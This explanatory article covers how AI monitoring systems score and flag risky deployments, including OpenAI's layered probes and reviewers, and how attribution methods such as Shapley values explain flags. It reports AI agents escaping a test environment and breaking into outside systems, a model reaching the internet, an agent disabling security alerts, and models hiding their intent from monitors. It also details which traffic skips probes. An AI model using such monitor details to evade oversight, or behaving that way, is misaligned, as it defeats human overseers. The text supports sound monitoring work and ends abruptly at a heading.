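# Explaining why an AI monitoring system flags a deployment as risky

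## What a monitoring flag is and what explaining it involves

A *deployment* is an AI system in actual use, together with its tools, permissions and users. Organisations often run a separate program, called a *monitor*, alongside a deployment to watch for dangerous behaviour. The monitor reads the deployment's inputs, outputs, actions or internal model activity, and gives each case a number called the *risk score*. If the score reaches a fixed *threshold*, the monitor raises a *flag*, which is a decision that the case needs review or action.

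Whoever then has to act on the flag usually needs to know why it was raised. This may be an engineer deciding whether to halt a training run, or a customer whose conversation has just stopped. People use "Why was this flagged?" to ask at least three different questions, and a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another.

### What a monitor watches

The smallest thing anyone monitors is a single message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, which read only what the user sends. Anthropic's comparable system judges the message and reply together (*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, 2026). A true explanation of a flag can cite only what the monitor read, so if a monitor reads only inputs, nothing in the reply can have raised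 the score.

An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, calling tools along the way. Each step may look harmless alone, so monitors for agents usually read what the agent saw, wrote to itself and did over a longer stretch of the run. Monitoring can also cover a deployment as a whole. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags during training to catch new behaviours as they emerge, and the company uses those signals when deciding whether to continue, change or pause the training. This kind of alarm is about the rate of flags, and reading any one transcript will not explain why that rate rose.

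### Probes, text classifiers and language-model reviewers

The cheapest monitor is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Text reaches the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at any given layer of the model each token has its own list of activations, x. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues consider has a learned list of weights, w, of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products for each token, averages over all n tokens, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ:

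score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low.

One dangerous sentence in a very long prompt barely changes the mean, so Kramár and colleagues built a variant with several scoring units, each of which keeps only its highest-scoring token. This changes the explanation of a flag, because a few token positions now produce the whole score, whereas every token contributes to an average. Probes can also target things other than misuse. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting a loophole in its task instead of doing what the designers wanted.

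A *trained text classifier* is a separate model, trained on labelled examples, that scores words rather than activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two classifiers in sequence. A light one screens every exchange, and a slower, more accurate one checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. The first stage can flag generously because its flag sends an exchange on for checking and does not refuse the user. The paper also found that combining probes with text classifiers improved detection. When a flag comes from such a combination, an explanation that covers only the words or only the activations leaves out part of the cause.

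The most expensive option is a *language-model reviewer*, a general-purpose model that receives written instructions and the material to judge, then returns a verdict. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the verdict is the decision, with no threshold applied. A reviewer can also read an agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early case in which models often wrote their plans to subvert a task in plain words ("Let's hack"), and a second model could catch them by reading the chain of thought.

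Developers tend to chain these monitors together to save money. Kramár and colleagues put a probe in front of a language model and set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes a case if the score is at or below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above the upper one, and otherwise lets the language model decide. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the combined system had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe's score therefore determines which monitor an explanation should describe.

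### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives a larger working example, the system OpenAI runs on its own most capable models. The company expanded its monitoring after an incident in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post describes four automated layers, numbered from 0, backed by human responders.

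Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026). Everything the probes flag goes on to Layer 1, along with a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company includes this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour.

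Layer 1 is a language-model reviewer. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted, and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Suspicious cases go to Layer 2, an investigating agent that can read the full history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, which may need someone to step in, and for behaviour that is only worth studying. Layer 3, which covers only sensitive work, compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. For work that does not go through Layer 3, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

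Two workloads skip the probes: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on frontier models, and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Both workloads go straight to the Layer 1 reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room in its memory.

So a case can reach Layer 1 because a probe scored it highly, because it was drawn at random, or because no probe runs on its workload. Anyone who opens a case to find out what the probe reacted to needs to know which of these applies, since a randomly drawn case is there by chance and a Codex case has no probe score to explain.

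The people who review flags may have little time. In September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. False alarms limit how widely OpenAI can provide such fast review. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour, that alerts from other traffic are handled during working hours, and that paging is off for internal Codex traffic. In the version for outside customers, flagged cases do not routinely reach OpenAI's staff. Where the set-up allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, so the user is the one who reads the explanation.

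### How often flags are wrong

Three rates describe how well a monitor sorts cases. *Recall* is the share of truly risky cases that the monitor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky. The last two are easy to confuse, but when risky cases are rare, a monitor can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision.

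Risky runs are probably rare. OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About a thousand conversations set off moderate alerts that needed human review, and none reached the top level of severity, according to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron* (2026). Alerts are not the same as truly risky runs, but if, for illustration, one run in 10,000 were risky, a million runs would include 100 risky ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the risky runs and 9,999 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would see more than a hundred false alarms for each real case, and most of the explanations attached to the flags would be for mistakes.

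Recall is harder to measure, since nobody sees the cases a monitor misses. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic helps estimate how much. Suppose the probes flag 40 truly risky runs, and a 5% sample of everything else turns up 3 more. Multiplying those 3 by 20 gives roughly 60 missed runs, so recall is about 40%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 3 cases, and it counts only the risky runs that the later layers can recognise.

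### A monitor with three facts

Real monitors have thousands or millions of parameters. A much smaller one is enough to show where explanations go wrong. Consider a monitor that reads three yes/no facts about an agent's run:

- A: the agent handled credentials, such as passwords or access keys.
- B: the agent sent data outside the organisation.
- C: the agent ran without human approval.

Each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the score is

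score = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10C + 0.50AB

The last term, AB, equals 1 only when A and B are both true, so it adds 0.50 only when the agent both handled credentials and sent data outside. Sending data outside adds nothing by itself.

| Facts that are true | Score |
|---|---|
| None, or B alone | 0.10 |
| C alone, or B and C | 0.20 |
| A alone | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

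The monitor flags a case when its score is at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the monitor flags a run in which all three facts are true, because that run scores 0.90.

### Three questions inside "why was this flagged?"

Every case starts with a score of 0.10. This one scored high because handling credentials added 0.20, running without approval added 0.10, and the combination of credentials and outgoing data added 0.50. An *attribution* is a set of numbers that divides a score among the inputs in this way. The difficulty is how to split the 0.50 between credentials and outgoing data.

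Or they might want to know why that score counted as a flag, which depends on the threshold of 0.75. If a human had approved the run, the score would have been 0.80, and the monitor would still have flagged it. The lack of human approval (fact C) therefore partly explains why the score was high, but not why the monitor flagged the case. A team that missed this distinction might add an approval step to the workflow, run the agent again, and get the same flag. If the threshold were 0.85, the approval step would have prevented the flag, even though the agent, what it did and the formula would be the same.

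The person asking may instead want to know why the agent sent those credentials outside. The formula doesn't take the reason into account, so the score is 0.90 whether the agent was stealing the keys or following a user's instruction to copy them to a new server. OpenAI describes a real case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover notifications from a monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts. If a monitor flagged such a run, "it switched off security alerts" could explain the score well without telling the reviewer whether the agent was hiding something or had misunderstood. Conversely, "it misunderstood the user" might be true of the agent but wrong as an explanation of the score, if the monitor would have given the same number to deliberate sabotage.

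People can just as easily mistake a change in the threshold for a change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the organisation lowers its threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 on Monday and the agent's usual run gets its first flag on Tuesday. An observer who sees only the flags will conclude that the agent has changed.

Evidence about the agent's behaviour has to come from outside the score, and the best available source is often the agent's own written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. However, training can make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In its 2025 work, OpenAI found that penalising models for writing down bad intentions did not stop most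 of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intent.

### Faithful explanations, convincing explanations and correct flags

An explanation of a monitor's output is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced that output, whether or not it sounds convincing. Suppose the flagged run came with the explanation "The agent sent data outside the organisation without human approval." Most reviewers would accept this, because both facts are true and together sound like a good reason to worry. But the explanation is unfaithful, because a run with only those two facts scores 0.20. The score passed the 0.75 threshold because the run combined credentials with outgoing data, and the explanation omits the credentials. Rereading the transcript would not reveal the problem, since the transcript confirms everything the explanation says. Detecting it requires testing the monitor itself, for instance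 by changing an input and seeing whether the score moves as the explanation implies. This is a practical concern with language-model reviewers, which write fluent reasons for their verdicts that may not be what led to them.

Whether the flag was correct is a separate question from whether its explanation is faithful. If the agent was moving access keys to the organisation's new backup provider, as its user had asked, the run was harmless and the flag is a false positive. "Credentials plus outgoing data" is still a faithful explanation, and a useful one, because an engineer can learn from it that this monitor cannot distinguish a backup from a theft. If the agent was stealing the keys, the flag is correct, but the explanation about outgoing data and missing approval is still unfaithful. This error is harder to catch because the reviewer confirms the theft and sees no reason to doubt the explanation.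 The reviewer then believes that the monitor responds to unapproved data transfers, when it would give an unapproved transfer alone a score of 0.20 and let it through.

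## Dividing a risk score among its inputs

An attribution gives each input i a number, φᵢ. In the most common kinds, these numbers add up to the difference between the case's score and the score of a *baseline*, a reference input used for comparison. To explain the flagged run in the three-fact example, an attribution has to split the 0.50 that credentials and outgoing data added jointly, and the monitor's formula doesn't determine how to split it.

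### The Shapley value

The best-known way of choosing these numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. For a monitor, the inputs take the place of the employees and the score takes the place of the profit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this use of the rule SHAP. The share of input i is

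φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- d is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the monitor's score when the inputs in S have their values from the case and all the others have their baseline values.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the score when i also switches from its baseline value to its actual value.
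- The fraction is a weight (3! means 3 × 2 × 1). If the inputs switch over one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the inputs in S switch before i does.

The Shapley value is therefore the average change an input makes over all the orders in which the inputs could switch. Three facts have six orders. With a baseline in which all three facts are absent, the score starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.90:

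| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The averages add up to 0.80, which is 0.90 minus 0.10. Whichever of A and B switches later is assigned the whole 0.50. Each switches later in half of the orders, so each receives an average of 0.25. Credentials also receive the 0.20 that they add by themselves.

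The 0.25 for outgoing data is an average of two effects. Adding outgoing data to an otherwise empty run doesn't change the score, and removing it from the flagged run lowers the score by 0.50. No change to outgoing data in any run of this monitor moves the score by 0.25.

### Changing the baseline

If the baseline instead includes C, the run is compared with one that lacked human approval but involved no credentials and no outgoing data. This baseline scores 0.20, which leaves 0.70 to divide. C has the same value in the run and the baseline, so switching it changes nothing in any order. A and B keep their shares of 0.45 and 0.25, but C's share falls from 0.10 to zero, even though the monitor, the run and its score of 0.90 haven't changed.

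Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. If an engineer wants to know why this run scored higher than an idle, supervised one, the answer should include the 0.10 added by the missing approval. If the agent always works unsupervised and the engineer wants to know what was different this time, the missing approval explains nothing. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) draws on research showing that when people explain things to each other, they ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. In an attribution, the baseline is the alternative that the run is compared with.

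If nobody chooses a baseline, software often uses a row of zeros, and what a zero means depends on how someone set up the log. If the log records "a human approved the run" instead of "the run lacked approval", a flagged run without approval has a 0 in that column. The all-zeros baseline also has a 0 there, so the missing approval gets no share of the risk score. Chen, Covert and colleagues show the same effect in a linear model that includes a person's sex. Being male gets a share of zero when men are coded as 0 and −10 when men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

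A *fixed* baseline like these is a single reference input. Many teams prefer to average over a set of reference inputs, such as last month's runs, in one of two main ways. A *marginal* baseline fills in the absent inputs from randomly chosen reference runs, whether or not they fit with the inputs that are present. If 80% of the reference runs lacked approval, C's share becomes 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02, because C is absent from only 20% of them. A *conditional* baseline uses only reference runs that match the case on the inputs that are present.

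The marginal and conditional baselines agree when the inputs are statistically independent, but they can differ when the inputs are related. Suppose the monitor also receives a fact D, that the run took place at night, and gives it no weight. Half of the reference runs lacked approval (C), these were exactly the night runs, and neither fact is related to credentials or outgoing data. The marginal baseline gives C 0.05 and D nothing. The conditional baseline gives each of them 0.025, because either fact implies the other, so D gets a share of the score even though it didn't affect it.

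### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this form to argue that conditional baselines are wrong in principle. Their reasoning is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, so you find out what one input does by setting it by hand in the program and leaving the others as they usually are. This breaks any link between the inputs, as a marginal baseline does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with a conditional baseline and used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal baseline was the correct one, and that attempts to improve on it made the explanations worse.

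Conditional baselines also have a practical weakness because, in real data, few past cases match a new one exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, show that if every value in a case is unique in the data, whichever input is switched first gets the entire difference. Averaged over every order, all the inputs then get equal shares, whatever the model does. They also trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, and the conditional method gave non-zero shares to the other seven.

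Marginal and fixed baselines have the opposite problem, which is that they make the monitor score cases that could never occur. Suppose an agent can't send data outside the organisation without an access key. Then no real run has B without A, but a sixth of the weight in the calculation for A rests on the score for B alone, and a third on the score for B and C together. Compare a second monitor:

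score = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10C + 0.50B

The second monitor gives the same score as the original to every run that can happen. Yet with all facts absent in the baseline, A's share of the flagged run's score falls from 0.45 to 0.20, and B's rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The whole difference comes from impossible runs. A conditional baseline would give the two monitors the same attribution. A developer could also exploit this gap. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave innocuously on the artificial inputs that a SHAP program generates, so the explanations look fair.

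Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and give an experiment in favour of each. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and set the inputs to their averages one at a time, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some inputs near the top that the model hardly used. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it gave credit to some that the model had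 dropped. Marginal values did better with a model that spreads weight over correlated genes, and fitting that model took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values had taken six hours.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to how the loan experiment measures success. It argues that testing explanations by how well they move the model's output already assumes that the model is what matters, and that being "true to the model" removes the model from the setting in which it affects people. This criticism matters when an auditor wants to know whether a monitor flags some group of users more often because it relies on a stand-in for group membership. A conditional baseline can help find such stand-ins. A marginal or fixed baseline is better for a reviewer with one flag to clear, who needs to know only what the monitor responded to in that run. It should still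 come with a check on how many of the artificial runs behind it were impossible.

### Computing the shares

The formula requires v(S) for every subset S of the inputs, and d inputs have 2^d subsets. That means 8 scores for three facts, about a million for 20 facts, and about 2 × 10^90 for a 300-word message. With a marginal baseline, each score is an average over many reference runs.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets around this by fitting a straight-line model to a sample of the sets. The model predicts the score as φ₀ plus the φᵢ of every input in the set, where φ₀ is the baseline's score. In the fit, each set has the weight

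(d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the line to match the baseline's score and the case's score exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit includes all the sets, its coefficients are the Shapley values. With 20 inputs, a set of one input has a weight of 0.05 and a set of ten has a weight of about one in a million. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that most sets therefore contribute little, so KernelSHAP can concentrate on those that contribute most. The result is then an estimate, which can change from one sample to the next.

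Seeing Shapley values as a fitted line also shows how much they leave out. For the flagged run, the line predicts a score of 0.55 with credentials alone and 0.35 with outgoing data alone, but the monitor's actual scores are 0.30 and 0.10. No choice of three shares can reproduce all eight scores, because adding shares can't represent interactions between inputs.

TreeSHAP is exact but works only on monitors made of decision trees, which reach a score by asking a series of yes/no questions about the inputs. A tree has few possible endpoints however many inputs there are. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of all sets of inputs would reach each endpoint without listing the sets. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of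 endpoints in any tree and D is the trees' depth. For 100 trees with 64 endpoints and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps. TreeSHAP has a conditional and a marginal version, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends that anyone who publishes an attribution state choices like this one, since every method involves them.

### Monitors that read text

A fact about a run is either true or false, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for a word in a message to be absent. Each method defines this absence differently.

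*Integrated gradients* needs a monitor with a gradient, that is, one for which software can calculate how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the monitor's score, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for input i. Neural networks turn each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Each xᵢ is one of these numbers, and a token's share is the sum of the shares of its numbers. An embedding of all zeros usually stands for an absent word. Neither that embedding nor the points between it and the actual text are embeddings of real words, so the monitor is again scoring inputs that never occur in use. If A, B and C could vary smoothly from 0 to 1, integrated gradients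 would give 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10, the same as the Shapley values.

*LIME* needs only the ability to run the monitor many times. It makes variants of the message by deleting words at random, scores each variant, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. Variants closer to the original count for more. As Lundberg and Lee write it, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

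where L is the error of g on the variants, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, which keeps the explanation down to a few words. An absent word is one with a count of zero in the text. The result depends on how steeply the weighting falls. Suppose, in the three-fact example, that each fact removed multiplies a variant's weight by the same factor, and that there is no penalty. If all variants count equally, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.25. As the weight concentrates on variants with at most one fact missing, A rises towards 0.70 and B towards 0.50.

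*Word removal* takes out one word at a time, rescores the message, and reports the fall in the score. The tool may delete the word or replace it with a blank or neutral token, and the results can differ. Deletion can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "do not send the keys" loses its "not". For the flagged run, removal gives 0.70 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.10 for C. These add up to 1.30, but the total to explain was only 0.80. The interaction between A and B is counted twice because removing either one eliminates it. Redundant words can instead get scores that are too low. If a message contains both "password" and "passphrase", and either would have been enough for a high score, removing one at a time changes nothing and both words get zero.

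| Method | What stands in for an absent word | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Whatever the chosen baseline has in its place | 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | Usually an embedding of all zeros | 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 |
| LIME | Nothing: the word's count is zero | 0.45–0.70, 0.25–0.50, 0.10 |
| Word removal | A gap, a blank or a neutral token | 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 |

The methods' results differ more on larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. A removal score has a clearer meaning because it is the score the monitor would have given without that word. Whether the drop from the original score would have cancelled the flag depends on the threshold.

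### The argument from axioms

Supporters of Shapley values have an argument for preferring them to everything else in the table. It starts from four *axioms*, requirements that any fair division of a score should meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the case's score minus the baseline's.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
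- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

The next premise is the theorem that a method satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is the Shapley value (*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, 2022). In the three-fact monitor, for example, the score exceeds its starting value of 0.10 by 0.20A + 0.10C + 0.50AB, and linearity allows each term to be divided separately. In the term 0.50AB, C is a dummy and gets nothing. A and B have the same effect, so they must get equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to add up to 0.50, so each must get 0.25. Every function of yes/no inputs breaks down into terms like these, so the axioms fix every share. The conclusion is that the Shapley value is the right explanation of the score.

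The theorem is sound, but it needs all four axioms. Lundberg and Lee stated a version that they thought made symmetry unnecessary, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. Always switching the inputs over in one fixed order meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives different shares. For the flagged run, the order A, B, C gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. There can be a good reason to use a fixed order. For example, an agent has to obtain credentials before it can send them anywhere. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes dropping symmetry so that an attribution can reflect which inputs cause which.

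A more damaging objection is that the axioms don't determine the shares until someone chooses a baseline. The theorem applies to v, a function that scores sets of inputs, but the monitor supplies only f, which scores complete cases. Deriving v from f requires deciding how to represent an absent input, which the axioms don't specify. Fixed, marginal and conditional baselines each give a unique set of Shapley values, and the sets differ. The axioms can also hold for v and fail for f. In the example with the night runs, D got a share of 0.025 although the monitor ignores it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because D changes v under a conditional baseline.

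Sundararajan and Najmi tried to repair the argument by stating the axioms for the model itself, with a fixed baseline as part of the problem. They found that the four axioms no longer single out one method when inputs can take many values. The axioms single out the Shapley value with a fixed baseline if we also require that a change of units makes no difference, and that raising an input never lowers its share if doing so never lowers the score. A separate proof singles out integrated gradients by replacing the requirement about raising an input with the requirement that shares be proportional to the inputs when the score depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. The two methods can give different results. If the score is the cube of the sum of two inputs, 5 and 1, integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46.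 Each method is the only one that meets its own list of requirements, so uniqueness can't decide between them.

The linearity axiom, which game theorists often call additivity, also has problems. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and dummy). It isn't clear why someone who wants to understand one score should care how shares would combine if a second score were added to it. Kumar and colleagues also show that when a model multiplies together independent inputs that average zero, the axiom leads to every input getting exactly the same share, even when one is far larger than the rest.

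Sundararajan and Najmi defend the axiom by saying that since an attribution represents a model as a sum, it should at least preserve any sums the model already contains. Kumar and colleagues concede that without the axiom, a method could give equal shares to every input that matters in a purely additive model, which would be useless. Linearity would also help a team whose monitor averages a probe's score with a text classifier's, because they could explain the two separately and average the explanations. But many monitors aren't sums. A probe passes its total through the function σ, and a cascade uses thresholds to decide which monitor scores the case, so this convenience often doesn't extend past the first component.

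*Feature Importance* (2023) questions even efficiency, asking why importance should add up when inputs interact and what a Shapley value of 7.2 is supposed to mean. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which an input crucial to a prediction gets a Shapley value of zero, while an input that plays no part in explaining it gets the largest value.

Shapley values are the only option for someone who wants shares that add up, has chosen a baseline that matches their question, and is content to split each interaction equally among the inputs involved. The axioms give no reason to want those things, and an engineer deciding what to change in a workflow may well not want them.

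### What the impossibility theorems prove

That engineer would probably take a large positive share to mean that reducing the input would lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their main theorem covers every method that is *complete*, their word for efficiency, and *linear* in a weaker sense than the axiom. This weaker condition requires only that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

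An input's share of a risk score doesn't show whether a small change in that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a monitor's only input is the number of megabytes an agent sent, and it gives a score of 0.10 for 0 MB and 0.80 for 10 MB. With 0 MB as the baseline, completeness requires the input's share at 10 MB to be 0.70, whatever scores the monitor gives for other amounts. If the score climbs steadily all the way through 10 MB, sending slightly less would lower it. If the score instead peaks at 8 MB and is falling by 10 MB, perhaps because very large transfers in the training data were mostly routine backups, sending slightly less would raise it.

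The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any rule that uses only the attribution to distinguish between any two ways the score might respond to an input near the case, such as rising and falling. The rule has a lowest probability of being right across all models that respond one way, and another across all that respond the other way. These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves. The proof works by altering a model far from the case, where the baseline lies. This can give the input any share without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

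This requires two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its value in the case, and some of the baseline lies outside that range. (Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for discrete inputs with more than a few values.) The second is that the class of possible models includes simple functions made of straight pieces, as the class of moderately sized neural networks does.

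A worst-case result may not hold for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets involved text or monitoring, so how badly these methods do on real monitors is still unknown.

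The theorem is about what a user can infer from an attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements together, because SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements. Shapley values remain a correct division of the score relative to their baseline, and if the monitor is linear, they also show exactly how it behaves. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the monitor can also change the input and see how the score changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a model whose output changes at a limited rate is sensitive to a group of ten inputs.

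The theorem doesn't cover yes/no facts, but the same mistake is possible with them. A monitor with the formula 0.10 + 0.45A + 0.25B + 0.10C gives the flagged run the same score and Shapley values as the original monitor does. Removing the outgoing data would lower the score to 0.65 under this formula, but to 0.40 under the original. With three facts, printing the table of eight scores is simpler than using an attribution.

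*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated group, so a faithful ranking changes from one model to the next. If a team retrains its monitor on the same data, the top reason for a flag may therefore change even though the flags stay the same. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions, and that attributions to groups of inputs avoid the problem.

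Grouping inputs also avoids splitting an interaction between them. If credentials and outgoing data count as one input, the flagged run's shares are 0.70 for the pair and 0.10 for the missing approval, and a reviewer can see that the two facts mattered together. The formula shows which inputs to group in the three-fact monitor, but someone has to find the groups in a learned monitor, either by running it on many combinations or, as *Sum-of-Parts* proposes, by building a network that learns them in training.

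## How the threshold turns a score into a flag

An attribution divides a score among the inputs, but a reviewer has to respond to the decision to flag. An input can raise the score without affecting the flag, as the missing approval did in the three-fact example. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that explaining a score is therefore a different task from explaining a decision, and that attributions explain decisions badly.

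### Attributing the score and attributing the decision

Their simplest example is a system with three yes/no inputs that decides "yes" when its score is at least 1:

score = X₁ + X₂ + 10X₁X₃ + 10X₂X₃

When all three inputs are present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. X₃ has the largest share, yet it can't affect the decision. It adds nothing unless X₁ or X₂ is present, and if either is present the score is already at least 1.

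Attributing the decision instead of the score, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, gives shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This correctly leaves out X₃, but the shares still don't determine which removals would change the decision. A system whose score is X₁X₂ gets the same shares, yet removing either X₁ or X₂ changes its decision, whereas in the original system only removing both does. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a system in which an input has a share of zero even though removing it would change the decision. That input turns the decision on in some switching orders and off in others, so its effects average to zero.

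They propose a *counterfactual explanation* instead. Write C(I) for the decision on case I, and I′(E) for the same case with every input in the set E moved to its baseline value. Then E is a counterfactual explanation if

- C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), so changing the whole set changes the decision, and
- C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ inside E, so changing only part of the set does not.

The second condition excludes inputs that make no difference. A set of two inputs can still qualify when an input outside the set would have been enough by itself, so one flag can have several explanations of different sizes.

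### One run at four thresholds

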